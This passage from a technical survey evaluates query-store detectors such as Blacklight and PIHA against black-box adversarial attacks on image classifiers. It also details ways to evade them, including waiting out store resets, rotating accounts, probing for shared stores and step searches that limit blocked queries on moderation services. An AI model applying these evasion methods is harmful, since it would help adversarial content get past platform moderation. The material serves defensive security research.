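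Hashing the windows takes about 99 percent of Blacklight's time, so its speed depends much more on the size of the image than on the size of the store. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values and, with w = 50 and p = 1, 150,479 windows. Raising p to 25 reduces the number of windows to about 6,000. Li and colleagues also moved the hashing to a graphics card, which made it 20 times faster and cut the time to 0.4 milliseconds for CIFAR-10 and 20 milliseconds for ImageNet.

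Each hash value takes 32 bytes, so a fingerprint of 50 values takes 1.6 kilobytes, regardless of the size of the image. That is about half the size of an uncompressed CIFAR-10 image and 1 percent of the size of a 224×224 one, but three times the size of Chen and colleagues' 512-byte encoding. A million fingerprints fit into 2 gigabytes. Li and colleagues cite a figure of 300 million images a day for Facebook's content moderation. Fingerprints for one day of that traffic would take about 480 gigabytes, which a service of that size could easily store.

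### Blacklight against unmodified attacks

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight on MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. They ran eight attacks, each on 1,000 images per dataset (500 for ImageNet), and every attack had to produce a particular wrong label. Six of the attacks appear earlier in this report. Of the other two, ECO uses the classifier's probabilities but searches among a finite set of changes instead of estimating a gradient. The Policy-Driven attack is a version of HSJA in which a neural network learns which directions to try.

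The perturbation budget was 0.05, measured in ℓ∞ or in a version of ℓ2 that adjusts for image size. The exception was ℓ∞ attacks on MNIST, which needed a budget of 0.1 to succeed. Each cell of the table gives the CIFAR-10 result first, then the ImageNet result.

| Attack | Success without Blacklight | Queries to detection | Detection coverage | Success when Blacklight refuses flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
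| NES | 100% / 99% | 2 / 2 | 98.3% / 99.4% | 0% / 0% |
| NES, label-only | 89% / 20% | 2 / 2 | 98.7% / 98.2% | 0% / 0% |
| ECO | 89% / 93% | 2 / 2 | 99.4% / 99.6% | 0% / 0% |
| HSJA | 100% / 99% | 7 / 7 | 97.1% / 98.7% | 0% / 0% |
| QEBA | 99% / 100% | 6 / 6 | 96.9% / 98.3% | 0% / 0% |
| SurFree | 100% / 100% | 8 / 7 | 96.8% / 97.6% | 0% / 0% |
| Policy-Driven | 100% / 100% | 7 / 8 | 97.3% / 99.1% | 0% / 0% |
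| Boundary Attack | 95% / 74% | 25 / 42 | 64.4% / 95.1% | 0% / 0% |

Detection was about as fast on the other two datasets, and no attack succeeded there within 100,000 queries either. Blacklight improves on Chen and colleagues' detector because it can match an attack's second query without waiting for 50 neighbours, and it keeps its stored fingerprints after a match.

HSJA and similar attacks are detected slightly later than NES, probably because they begin with a binary search between two different images, and the first few queries of that search are too far apart to match.

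The Boundary Attack is the exception, because it approaches the original slowly and takes many steps large enough to escape detection. On MNIST, GTSRB and CIFAR-10, Blacklight flagged only about 64 percent of its queries, and the first match came after 18 to 25 queries. When Li and colleagues let the attack run for a million queries, coverage rose to between 70 and 76 percent on these three datasets and to 97 percent on ImageNet, and the attack still never succeeded. The queries that pass are probably the larger, earlier steps, while the small steps that would bring the image within the budget produce matches. If so, overall coverage matters less than whether Blacklight catches the queries the attack depends on.

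Some of the zero success rates are weak evidence because the attack seldom succeeded even without a detector. On undefended MNIST classifiers, label-only NES succeeded on 1 percent of the images and the Boundary Attack on 21 percent. The results for HSJA, QEBA, SurFree and the Policy-Driven attack on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are much stronger evidence, because those attacks almost always succeeded when the classifier was undefended.

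Li and colleagues also tested Blacklight against Sparse-RS, an attack that searches for a universal patch, which is a small pattern that makes the classifier mislabel any picture it is placed on. Without a detector, Sparse-RS succeeded in 55 percent of attempts on CIFAR-10. Blacklight flagged 97.6 percent of its queries, and no attempt succeeded. Fingerprints detect patch attacks easily because the windows outside the patch do not change between two queries that use the same picture.

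Another test combined Blacklight with a CIFAR-10 classifier trained to resist transferred adversarial examples. A transfer attack failed in every case, and Blacklight detected the query-based attacks as well as before.

Feng and colleagues later repeated the basic test with the six attacks they had run against Chen and colleagues' detector. They used 100 images per attack from CIFAR-10, ImageNet and CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity portraits. None of the attacks succeeded against Blacklight. However, they stopped each unmodified attack at its first match, so the result shows that Blacklight flagged every attack at least once before it could finish, but not what would have happened if the attacker had kept going.

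Ali, Azad and colleagues note in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* that several such detectors have been described as 100 percent robust. But adapting the NES attack with OARS raised its success rate against Blacklight on CIFAR-10 from 0 to 99 percent. OARS uses the detector's refusals to learn how far apart queries must be to avoid detection.

### PIHA: hashing what the image looks like

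The hash values in a Blacklight fingerprint don't measure how similar two windows are. They are the same if the windows' rounded contents are the same, and unrelated if even one value has moved to another level. A perceptual hash, by contrast, is a short code for an image, and a small visible change to the image alters only a small part of the code. Choi, Shin and Choi (2023), in *PIHA*, built a detector around this type of hash.

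Feng and colleagues describe how PIHA computes its hash in three stages. It first applies a low-pass filter, which smooths the image and removes fine detail. Random noise like that added by NES is mostly fine detail, so the filter weakens it. For example, averaging each pixel with its eight neighbours would reduce independent noise to a third of its original strength.

PIHA then converts the image from red, green and blue values to either HSV or YCbCr. HSV describes a colour by its hue, saturation and brightness. YCbCr uses one number for brightness and two for colour. Both separate brightness from colour, whereas red, green and blue values mix them together.

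Finally, PIHA divides the image into blocks, by default 7×7 pixels, and computes their hashes with local binary patterns, an older method for describing texture. The basic version of this method compares a pixel with each of its eight neighbours and writes a 1 if the neighbour is at least as bright and a 0 otherwise. A pixel of brightness 100 whose neighbours have brightnesses of 90, 95, 105, 110, 120, 108, 97 and 92 gets the code 00111100. Adding 10 to all nine values leaves the code unchanged, because it depends only on which neighbours are darker than the pixel.

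PIHA compares two images by the normalised Hamming distance between their hashes, which is the share of positions at which the hashes differ. It rejects a query if the query's hash is within 0.05 of the nearest stored hash. Like Blacklight, it needs only one similar earlier query to report a match and does not require a trained encoder.

Adding 0.1 to every value of a CIFAR-10 image brightens it and moves about half of the values to a different Blacklight level. A window of 20 values then has almost no chance of staying the same, so Blacklight does not match the brighter copy to the original. PIHA should match them, because the local binary patterns it uses for brightness stay the same unless some values reach the top of the scale. PIHA is therefore closer in aim than Blacklight to Chen and colleagues' encoder, although its tolerance comes from a fixed formula instead of training.

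Li and colleagues considered ordinary perceptual hashes for Blacklight but rejected them because their tolerance of small changes makes them also match benign pictures of the same object. The later section on false alarms covers this problem.

According to Feng and colleagues, PIHA's designers reported that it withstands query blinding as well as unmodified attacks. Feng and colleagues' own tests of the unmodified attacks were less favourable. These are the success rates from the runs that ended at the first match:

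| Dataset | NES against PIHA | Square against PIHA | Other four attacks against PIHA | All six attacks against Blacklight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 14% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| CelebA-HQ | 39% | 23% | 0% | 0% |

The successful Square attacks took only three queries on average. Square needs no gradient estimate and accepts any wrong label, so it can finish before it has sent many similar images. Feng and colleagues attribute its lower risk of detection to this speed.

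The NES results are harder to explain. The successful attacks sent an average of 9,283 queries on ImageNet and 7,894 on CelebA-HQ without a single match. Nearly all the queries in each attack were tiny variations on one picture, so a hash meant to ignore small changes should have caught them at once.

One possible cause is that local binary patterns are unstable in smooth areas, such as a plain background behind a face. Neighbouring pixels there have almost the same brightness, so a little noise is enough to reverse many of the comparisons, and PIHA tolerates changes in only 5 percent of the hash. The low-pass filter should reduce the effect but may not remove it. The success rates fit this explanation but don't prove it. They are higher for large images, in which neighbouring pixels tend to be more alike, and highest for portraits. A direct test would count how many hash positions change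 between two NES queries in smooth and in textured parts of a picture.

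## Whose queries are stored, for how long, and what follows a match

An attacker can escape a match by finding an empty store, either by opening a new account or by waiting until the operator deletes old records. The response to a match matters too, since a ban costs the attacker an account and a refusal costs only one answer. Feng and colleagues describe four detectors that combine these choices differently:

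| Detector | Query store | Neighbours compared | Response to a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' detector | One per account | 50 | Ban the account |
| Blacklight | Shared by all users | 1 | Refuse the query |
| PIHA | Shared by all users | 1 | Refuse the query |
| IIoT-SDA, for malware classifiers in industry | One per account | 11 | Refuse the query |

### The cost of attacking from one account

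Chen and colleagues had in mind a service where opening an account requires, for example, a fee or a valid credit card or phone number. They also worked out what an attacker would pay to avoid detection altogether and keep a single account, assuming the attacker knows in advance which queries will match and clears the store just before each one.

If the store keeps each query for t hours, the attacker can clear it by waiting t hours. If it keeps only the last N queries, the attacker can push the old ones out by sending N unrelated pictures. To avoid d matches, the attacker waits d × t hours in the first case and sends about d × N unrelated pictures in the second.

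The best attack found was a version of NES that passes each query through an auto-encoder, here a network trained to alter an image heavily without changing its label. It needed 13,400 queries on average and caused 97 matches.

| Store keeps | Calculation | Cost of one adversarial example |
|---|---|---|
| Queries from the last 100 hours | 97 × 100 hours | 9,700 hours, or 404 days |
| The last 10,000 queries | 97 × 10,000 queries | 970,000 queries, or about $1,500 |
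| Nothing (no detector) | 13,400 queries | About $20 |

Google Cloud Vision charged $1.50 per thousand queries in 2019. Storing 10,000 encodings per user would have cost the operator less than a tenth of a cent per user each month.

These figures depend heavily on the length of the attack. The detector flags at most one query in 51, so a short attack causes few matches. In Feng and colleagues' later test, HSJA needed about 1,000 queries, not counting those used to check for a detector. That means about 20 matches, and the figures fall to 83 days or $300. Square needed about 17 queries, so it would usually finish before the store held the 50 queries the detector needs for its first comparison.

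The $1,500 figure also applies only if the filler queries are useless to the attacker. Someone who wants many adversarial examples could send a few dozen queries about one picture, then a few dozen about the next, and work through several hundred pictures before returning to the first. By then the store has dropped the earlier queries about it. Every query now contributes to an attack, so the price of each adversarial example falls back towards $20. An attacker who has to wait for stored queries to expire can likewise work on other pictures in the meantime.

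### Attackers with many accounts

An attacker with more than one account can also shorten the wait by spreading queries across the accounts. Ten accounts would reduce the 404 days to about 40, and 98 would eliminate the wait.

Li and colleagues therefore consider per-account stores inadequate. In their example from the first section, the attacker gets 322 of 328 queries answered but loses six accounts. A more careful attacker first uses a test account to find out how many queries lead to a ban, say 50, and then sends only 30 from each account. The same attack then takes 11 accounts, and the attacker loses none of them because the detector never reports a match. If the store keeps queries for a fixed time, the attacker can reuse the accounts once the old queries expire.

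Neither team measured the price of a replacement account. Fake accounts appear to be common where accounts are free. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (2011) describes a detector that led Renren, then China's largest online social network, to ban over 100,000 fake accounts between August 2010 and February 2011. More than 70 percent of the fake accounts had no links to other fake ones, so a search for clusters of fake accounts would have missed most of them. Accounts that require a valid credit card are presumably harder to get in bulk, so bans would probably work better there.

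### A shared store and its resets

Blacklight puts all users' queries in one store. An attacker gains nothing by switching accounts, because queries from the new account still match those sent from the old one. But the store grows with the traffic of the whole service. Li and colleagues assume that the operator has limited storage and empties the store every day or two.

A patient attacker can exploit this by stopping at each refusal and resuming after the next reset. Li and colleagues ran 100 instances of this pause-and-resume attack on CIFAR-10 with each of five attack methods. The first three columns of the table below give their results, and the last two convert the number of resets into time.

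| Attack | Average queries | Average resets | Time with daily resets | Time with hourly resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSJA | 1,121 | 1,092 | 3 years | 46 days |
| Boundary Attack | 6,160 | 2,285 | 6 years | 95 days |
| NES | 12,695 | 11,471 | 31 years | 1.3 years |
| ECO | 16,591 | 16,590 | 45 years | 1.9 years |
| NES, label-only | 67,099 | 65,837 | 180 years | 7.5 years |

Li and colleagues conclude that the attack is highly impractical because the fastest method, HSJA, takes 1,092 days. But that time mostly reflects the roughly 1,100 queries HSJA needs, since every method except the Boundary Attack gets only about one query through per reset. The Boundary Attack gets 2.7 through because it takes larger steps.

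An attack that needs fewer queries will finish sooner. The store is empty after a reset, so the next query always gets an answer, and an attack can't need more resets than queries. In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) measured a median of 328 queries for RayS on ImageNet, with a smaller perturbation than Li and colleagues allowed. With daily resets, an attack of that length would take at most 328 days. Square's 17 queries on CIFAR-10 would take at most 17 days. Both attacks accept any wrong label, which is easier than producing the particular label Li and colleagues required. Even so, three years is not a safe minimum. The attack by Liu and colleagues that Blacklight failed to detect would not have to wait for a reset.

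The time an attack takes is also proportional to the reset interval, which depends on traffic and storage. A service that receives 300 million images a day would fill a store of a million fingerprints, the largest that Li and colleagues tested, in about five minutes. If the service emptied the store each time it was full, HSJA would finish in less than four days.

A service that large can afford a much bigger store. A year of its fingerprints would take up about 175 terabytes, which would cost roughly $4,600 a month at the cloud storage price that Chen and colleagues used. But bulk storage is slower to search than working memory, and the more pictures a store holds, the more likely an innocent query is to match one of them.

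Even a long interval between resets only delays the attacker's first result. An attacker can work on a thousand unrelated pictures at once, sending one query about each after every reset, and will have a thousand adversarial examples at the end of the three years.

Some later detectors don't delete everything at once. Lee and colleagues' detector sorts similar queries into groups and, when memory runs short, discards the groups that have gone longest without a new query. This keeps a continuous attack in memory, but if an attacker pauses, their queries will be among the first discarded. To catch attacks that stop and start, *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) links each query to the most similar earlier ones and keeps the suspicious groups when it clears the rest. This should work best if the attacker sends a burst of queries before each pause, since one or two queries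 per reset may not look suspicious.

### Banning, refusing or misleading

Li and colleagues designed Blacklight to refuse every query that matches. They decided against banning accounts because a false alarm would lock an innocent user out, while an attacker with many accounts would hardly be affected. They also considered sending the attacker misleading answers, but that would take more computation and record-keeping, and the operator would have to make sure that none of the false answers happened to be correct.

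Refusal works only if the detector flags most of the attack's queries, because each refusal withholds just one answer. If Chen and colleagues' detector refused queries instead of banning accounts, the attacker would still get 98 percent of the answers, so that detector needs bans to have any effect. Blacklight flags about 97 percent of HSJA's queries on CIFAR-10, so it can refuse queries without banning accounts.

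An attacker can easily find out which type of store a service uses. Feng and colleagues propose sending the same image from one account until the detector reacts, then once from a second account. If the second account gets an immediate refusal, the store is shared. The test requires one extra account and, against Chen and colleagues' detector, about 50 queries.

The test also points to a privacy problem with shared stores. Anyone with a copy of a picture can send it from a new account, and a refusal suggests that another user has submitted nearly the same picture since the last reset.

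### What a ban gives away

Every ban or refusal gives the attacker some information about how the detector measures similarity. Chen and colleagues tried to estimate how much. An attacker without access to their encoder can only observe whether an account is banned. The simplest test is to send 51 images and see if a ban follows, which yields at most one bit of information.

The attacker learns more by noting when the ban comes. After 50 initial queries, the attacker sends images that each have a probability p of causing a match, and counts how many it takes. On average, this count is worth

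[−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] / p

bits. Chen and colleagues calculated that p should be about 1/18 to get the most information per query. Each account then yields about 5.6 bits and lasts for about 68 queries, 50 to start with and 18 more on average. They thought that copying the encoder would take thousands of accounts at this rate, since training a substitute model typically requires tens or hundreds of thousands of examples.

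That estimate may overstate how hard the attack is. If accounts cost much more than queries, the attacker can choose a smaller p. At p = 1/1,000, an account yields 11.4 bits, though it takes about 1,050 queries. More importantly, instead of copying the encoder, the attacker may only need to learn one number, the amount of random noise that keeps two queries from matching. Finding it to within a fiftieth of its possible range takes log₂ 50, or 5.6 bits, which is what one ban reveals under Chen and colleagues' estimate.

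Refusing queries gives an attacker information faster than banning accounts does. Blacklight can refuse an attacker's second query, so the attacker doesn't need to send 50 queries first, and keeps the account. If each query has an even chance of matching, each response gives the attacker one bit of information, about twelve times as much per query as with bans. OARS, covered in a later section, exploits this.

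To make bans less informative, Chen and colleagues suggest delaying them. The detector would note the match but cancel the account only when its number of queries reaches one of a few fixed values. They worked out two schedules for accounts limited to 2²⁰ queries, or about a million:

| Accounts cancelled at | Most information per ban | Extra queries for the attacker | Accounts needed for the best attack |
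|---|---|---|---|
| The next power of two | 4.4 bits | Up to 100% | About half of 97 |
| The next step in a series that grows by 10% (50, 55, 60.5 and so on, rounded) | 6.7 bits | Up to 10% | About 88 |

The 6.7 bits are the most an attacker can get with any strategy when there is a delay, whereas the 5.6 bits without a delay are what an attacker gets with one particular strategy. The maximum without a delay would be about 20 bits, because a ban could come after almost any of the million queries.

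A defender can't hide which query matched by delaying a refusal, because a refusal is only useful if it withholds the answer to that query, and this shows the attacker which one it was.

### Counting blocked queries separately

The calculations so far treat all queries as equally expensive unless they cause a match. Debenedetti and colleagues argue that this is wrong for services that screen content, such as a social network that blocks nudity. An attacker who wants to get a forbidden picture past the filter pays little for a query that the classifier accepts. If the classifier recognises the picture as forbidden, however, the attempt may count as a violation and lead to a suspension. They call such a query "flagged", although it has nothing to do with a query store; "blocked" avoids the confusion here. The cost of an attack is then

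cost = (total queries × basic cost) + (blocked queries × cost of being blocked)

Existing attacks do poorly on this measure because they were built to reduce the total number of queries. On ImageNet, with the original label treated as the forbidden one, 54 percent of HSJA's queries were blocked in an ℓ2 attack, 74 percent of RayS's and 84 percent of the Boundary Attack's.

Many of these queries come from binary searches for the boundary, in which about half the queries fall on the forbidden side. The alternative is to start on the permitted side and move towards the boundary in small steps, so that only the last query is blocked. The problem resembles a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking, using as few eggs as possible. With 1,000 possible positions for the boundary, the options are:

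| Search method | Total queries | Blocked queries |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the interval each time | 10 | About 5 |
| Take steps of about 32 positions, then single steps | Up to about 63 | 2 |
| Take single steps | Up to 1,000 | 1 |

Debenedetti and colleagues tested a version of RayS with single steps on a commercial detector of sexual images. It needed 311 queries, compared with 225 for ordinary RayS, but the detector blocked only 79 of them, compared with 172 for ordinary RayS. Meta's published rules restrict an account for a day after seven violations. At seven blocked queries per account, the new version would use up about 12 accounts and ordinary RayS about 25, so comparing the attacks by total queries alone would wrongly favor ordinary RayS.

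Permitted queries can also require many accounts. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, note that the single-step version of HSJA sends about a million permitted queries for every 100 blocked ones. On X, which allows 2,400 posts a day, the blocked queries would use up about 10 accounts if each account survived ten violations, while the permitted queries would need about 400 accounts if the attacker opened a new one at each daily limit.

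They therefore base the step size on the cost ratio. If a blocked query costs c times as much as a permitted one, the search tests the point 1/(c + 1) of the way from the permitted end of the interval to the blocked end. With equal costs this is a binary search, and as c grows it approaches a search in single steps. At c = 1,000, binary search cost about 2.5 times as much as their method.

Neither team counted matches in a query store, and small steps would cause many of them. In the ImageNet tests, the modified RayS moved each pixel value by 0.001 at a time. By the estimates in the previous section, Blacklight matches most CIFAR-10 images until every value changes by nearly 0.006. Against a service that uses both a violation limit and a stateful detector, the attacker would have to track matches as a third quantity, and the small steps that reduce blocked queries would increase matches.

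## False alarms and what they cost ordinary users

Ordinary users also send near-identical pictures. Video apps submit many frames a second, and fixed cameras record the same background all day. People photograph one object several times, upload a popular picture that someone else has already uploaded, or send a file again after the connection fails. A detector that treats near-identical pictures as a sign of an attack refuses these users' queries or bans their accounts.

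Exact copies alone are fairly common. Li and colleagues, who built Blacklight, downloaded 80,000 photographs from Flickr for each of 20 search words. On average, 1,036 of the photographs for a word (1.3 percent) were pixel-for-pixel copies of others, and for "toaster" the number was 3,298.

### Blacklight's own tests

Li and colleagues measured how often Blacklight flagged innocent traffic. It flagged 0.37 percent of a million ImageNet photographs when its store was never emptied. Photographs from Flickr should have been a harder test, since all the pictures for one search word ought to show the same kind of object. The average rate was again 0.37 percent, but it ranged from 0.03 percent for "fly" to 1.01 percent for "snail", so the rate at a real service would depend on what its users photograph.

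The video test used 587,137 frames from YouTube Faces, a collection of clips for face recognition research. Blacklight flagged 1.74 percent of the frames.

The Flickr and video tests also covered dhash, a perceptual hash that shrinks a picture to a few dozen grey pixels and records which pixel of each neighbouring pair is brighter. Dhash flagged over 10 percent of the Flickr photographs and 67 percent of the video frames. Programmers use perceptual hashes to find altered copies of known pictures, for example in copyright disputes, so the hashes have to tolerate much larger changes than an attack makes between queries.

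Before the Flickr and video tests, Li and colleagues removed pictures that were pixel-for-pixel copies of another. Exact copies have the same fingerprint, so Blacklight would have flagged every removed picture whose original was still in the set. Putting the copies back would raise the false alarm rate on Flickr from 0.37 to about 1.7 percent. Putting back the 33,227 frames they removed from the video test would raise its rate from 1.74 to about 7.3 percent.

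Blacklight as published rejects exact copies of earlier queries. An operator could avoid these extra false alarms by recognising the copies with an ordinary hash and returning the earlier answer, which gives an attacker no new information.

### Why other tests found many more false alarms

Lee and colleagues got a very different result in 2026. They built 100 sequences of 50 queries from each of four sources and counted how many Blacklight flagged, once with its recommended settings and once with settings they had tuned for accuracy. In the table, the noisy copies are versions of one picture, each with new random noise, and the camera stills are successive pictures from a video feed.

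| Source of the 100 sequences | CIFAR-10, recommended | CIFAR-10, tuned | ImageNet, recommended | ImageNet, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 53 | 100 | 41 |
| Random pictures | 0 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| Noisy copies of one picture | 97 | 0 | 76 | 0 |
| Camera stills | 100 | 0 | 96 | 0 |

The counts are more reliable than the percentages in the same paper. The paper reports that Blacklight, with the recommended settings, has an accuracy of 26 percent on CIFAR-10 and 28 percent on ImageNet, but the counts give 51 and 53 percent. The published percentages are lower because they don't include the 100 correctly flagged attacks among the correct answers.

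The paper also defines "false positive rate" in two ways. In this experiment, it is the share of innocent sequences that the detector flagged, which was 66 percent on CIFAR-10 and 63 percent on ImageNet. In another experiment, which mixed attack queries with ordinary pictures and camera stills, it is the share of flagged queries that were innocent, and the true positive rate is the share of flagged queries that came from an attack. Those two rates should add up to 100 percent, but in one test they are 28 and 100 percent, so Blacklight's false positive rates of 21 to 49 percent in that experiment are hard to interpret.

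Much of the gap between 1.74 percent of video frames and 96 to 100 percent of camera sequences arises because the first figure counts single frames and the second counts whole sequences. A long sequence gives the detector many chances to raise a false alarm. If each query had an independent 1.74 percent chance of a false alarm, 58 percent of 50-query sequences would contain at least one. At 7.3 percent, the estimated video rate with exact copies included, 98 percent would. This calculation is rough, because false alarms in video probably come in runs, which would lower both figures, but it suggests that the two results conflict much less than they appear to.

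Another difference is that the face and often the camera move in clips of people, whereas the stills from Lee and colleagues' camera feeds have largely the same background. If that background fills most of the picture, enough of the fingerprint can stay the same for two stills to match.

The result for noisy copies is harder to explain. Lee and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, two such copies should share almost no windows after Blacklight's rounding, so Blacklight should hardly ever match them. Either the noise was on a smaller scale, or their version of Blacklight matched more loosely than the published one. This uncertainty is a reason for some caution about the camera counts too.

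A second test on YouTube Faces also found many more false alarms than Li and colleagues did. For *Query Provenance Analysis*, a different team, whose first author is also named Li, drew 100 random videos, sent every frame as a query, and repeated this ten times. Blacklight flagged 31.68 percent of the frames and PIHA flagged 23.66 percent. The team's own detector, which examines groups of related queries, flagged 0.23 percent. The team attributes the high rates for Blacklight and PIHA to moments when the camera stays still for a second or so and successive frames are nearly identical.

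Both YouTube Faces tests counted single queries, so the unit can't explain this difference. Exact copies explain only part of it, since including them raises the original 1.74 percent to 7.3 percent. How the frames were prepared may also matter. For example, cropping each frame around the face removes the background and shifts the picture slightly from frame to frame, and Blacklight does not match shifted copies. The group had also loosened the threshold for PIHA, so two hashes could match while differing in 20 percent of positions instead of 5 percent. An operator who expects video can't rely on any of these figures and would have to measure the false alarm rate on the service's own traffic.

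### Loosening the threshold

A looser threshold catches attack queries that are less alike, but it also matches more innocent pictures. Li and colleagues lowered Blacklight's threshold for shared hash values from 25 to 15 to see if it could catch attacks that allow larger, more visible changes to the picture. They ran 20 attacks on CIFAR-10 for each entry in the table. The perturbation budgets are in ℓ2, adjusted for image size, and the usual budget is 0.05.

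| Attack and budget | Attacks detected, limit 25 | Attacks detected, limit 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, 0.15 | 75% | 100% |
| Boundary Attack, 0.2 | 40% | 95% |
| HSJA, 0.15 | 55% | 80% |
| HSJA, 0.2 | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 0.0% | 0.74% |

Li and colleagues describe this as a small increase in false positives. On a service that receives 300 million images daily, it would mean about 2.2 million more refusals a day. The lower limit also had no effect on HSJA at the largest budget.

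Lee and colleagues instead rounded pixel values less coarsely. This eliminated the false alarms on camera stills, but Blacklight then missed about half of the attacks.

### A theorem on the trade-off

Hooda and colleagues tried to prove in 2023 that a trade-off of this kind is unavoidable. They considered an attacker who takes an ordinary image and adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation β to each of its d pixel values, as NES does when it estimates a gradient. They asked how often a detector with false positive rate f can match the noisy copy to the original.

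They began with a simplified detector that rounds every pixel value to the nearest whole number and reports a match only if all the rounded values agree. They made the problem easy for the defender by assuming that each innocent image has its own grid point, with f the probability that it rounds to a different one. The noisy copy of an image that lies exactly on its grid point escapes if the noise moves at least one value by more than a half. Images elsewhere in the same cell escape at least as often, which gives

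detection rate ≤ 1 − [1 − (2Φ(1/(2β)) − 1)ᵈ] · (1 − f)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a CIFAR-10 image, d is 3,072. With f at 0.1 percent, the limit on detection drops from 99.8 percent at β = 0.1 to 7 percent at β = 0.15, where 1 is the width of a rounding level.

The published formula has (2 − 2Φ(1/(2β)))ᵈ in place of the expression in square brackets. This is the probability that every value moves by more than a half. For an image with thousands of values, it is practically zero, so the published upper limit is still valid but is practically 100 percent, which is too high to be useful.

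The main theorem covers more general detectors. It assumes that the detector turns each image x into features H(x), and that distances between features stay within fixed multiples of the pixel distances:

K_L · ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ‖H(x₁) − H(x₂)‖ ≤ K_U · ‖x₁ − x₂‖

Two images match if their features are at most τ apart. The proof has three steps:

1. A noisy copy can match the original only if the length of the noise is at most τ/K_L.
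2. Two innocent images always match if they are at most τ/K_U apart, so a low false positive rate requires a low threshold. If M is the average distance between innocent images, τ can be at most K_U · M/(1 − f). This follows from Markov's inequality, by which the share of pairs further apart than some distance is at most M divided by that distance.
3. Substituting this limit on τ into the first step gives a limit on detection.

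The result is

detection rate ≤ Pr(‖z‖ ≤ R), with R = (K_U/K_L) · (M/β) · 1/(1 − f)

where z is a list of d independent standard normal numbers. Hooda and colleagues write the same probability with gamma functions, as γ(d/2, R²/2)/Γ(d/2). The limit falls when the attacker adds more noise and rises when innocent images lie further apart. It also rises with f, so a defender who wants fewer false alarms has to accept a lower limit on detection.

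This limit is weak. The length of z is almost always close to √d, about 55 for CIFAR-10, so the limit stays near 100 percent unless R is below 55. That requires noise that moves the image further than the average distance between two innocent images. Chen and colleagues' pixel-distance threshold of 5.07 implies that this average is more than 5 on CIFAR-10, so the noise would need a standard deviation above 0.09, over 90 times the NES default of 0.001.

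The false positive rate also barely affects the limit. Raising f from 0.1 to 1 percent increases R by less than 1 percent.

Two of the assumptions fit real detectors poorly. The lower multiple K_L requires different images to have different features. No continuous encoder can do this while compressing 3,072 pixel values into 256 numbers, so the theorem does not cover Chen and colleagues' encoder. The theorem also assumes that features are continuous, but those of Blacklight and PIHA are not, as Hooda and colleagues acknowledge.

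The theorem also defines f for one pair of images, whereas a real detector compares each query with every stored query. Blacklight flagged about 3,700 of a million ImageNet pictures, and a million pictures form about 500 billion pairs. If each flagged picture matched one earlier picture, the false-alarm rate per pair was about one in 135 million.

### Tests of the trade-off, and its effect on attacks

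The experiments are better evidence for the trade-off than the theorem is. Hooda and colleagues estimated false positive rates for Blacklight and PIHA on a million images from ImageNet and a million from TinyImages, the large collection that CIFAR-10 comes from. For PIHA on ImageNet, they used 100,000 images and extrapolated. To measure detection, they added noise of several strengths to 100 images and varied each detector's threshold.

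In every case, a higher detection rate came with a higher false positive rate. Stronger noise made the trade-off worse, because the detector needed a looser threshold to catch the same share of noisy copies. PIHA could reach higher detection rates than Blacklight on the small images in TinyImages, but both did poorly on ImageNet once the noise's standard deviation exceeded 0.01.

They also tested K_U/K_L, since a larger ratio raises the theorem's upper limit. They added noise of 0.01 to 10,000 ImageNet pictures and divided the feature distance between each original and its noisy copy by their pixel distance. The results varied more for PIHA than for Blacklight, which suggests that PIHA has a larger K_U/K_L, and PIHA detected more of the noisy copies. This agrees with the theorem, but it compares only two detectors, and a higher upper limit doesn't cause a detector to do better.

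Adding more noise makes the attacker's gradient estimate less accurate. Hooda and colleagues followed gradients estimated with different amounts of noise and measured how much each one increased the classifier's error. Gradients estimated with more noise increased it less. An attacker therefore needs enough noise to avoid a match but not so much that the classifier's answers become useless, and a detector protects the classifier only if no amount of noise meets both conditions.

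Hooda and colleagues offer a second theorem to explain the loss of accuracy, but it can't be correct as published. It concerns an estimate from k random directions, and puts the probability that the estimated gradient's length is within a fraction e of the true length at no less than

1 − 2 · exp(−k − (1 + e)/(2β²))

With e = 0, k = 50 and β = 0.01, this would mean that the two lengths are almost certainly exactly equal, but the estimate as defined would typically be about 0.07 times the true length. The conclusion that more noise gives worse gradients doesn't depend on this theorem, because the experiment and the error bound for HSJA support it.

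### Most alarms are false when attacks are rare

Even with a low false positive rate, most alarms can be false, because innocent queries far outnumber attack queries. At Facebook's 300 million images a day, a false positive rate of 0.37 percent would mean about 1.1 million false alarms a day.

The next table shows the share of alarms that would be correct at that rate if the detector also flagged 97 percent of attack queries, which is roughly Blacklight's coverage of HSJA on CIFAR-10.

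| Attack queries in the day's traffic | Attack queries flagged | Innocent queries flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million (1%) | 2.9 million | 1.1 million | 73% |
| 300,000 (0.1%) | 291,000 | 1.1 million | 21% |
| 30,000 (0.01%) | 29,100 | 1.1 million | 2.6% |
| 3,000 (0.001%) | 2,910 | 1.1 million | 0.3% |

The last row is roughly the traffic from two or three HSJA attacks on small images. If those were the only attacks that day, innocent users would have triggered more than 99 percent of the alarms.

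The number of false alarms could well be higher. The 0.37 percent figure was measured on a store that never held more than a million pictures. A service of this size would pass that number within minutes, and each new picture could then match many more stored pictures. Real traffic also includes video and exact copies.

*Query Provenance Analysis* includes tests in which 1 percent of the traffic came from an attack, the most favourable case in the table. On ImageNet, 88 percent of Blacklight's alarms were correct when the attack was NES, but only 18 percent were correct when it was the Boundary Attack. The false positive rate was 0.14 percent in both tests. The results differed because Blacklight flagged 98 percent of the NES queries and only 3 percent of the Boundary Attack's. When an attack mostly avoids detection, an alarm is therefore also less likely to be correct.

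### A refused query and a banned account

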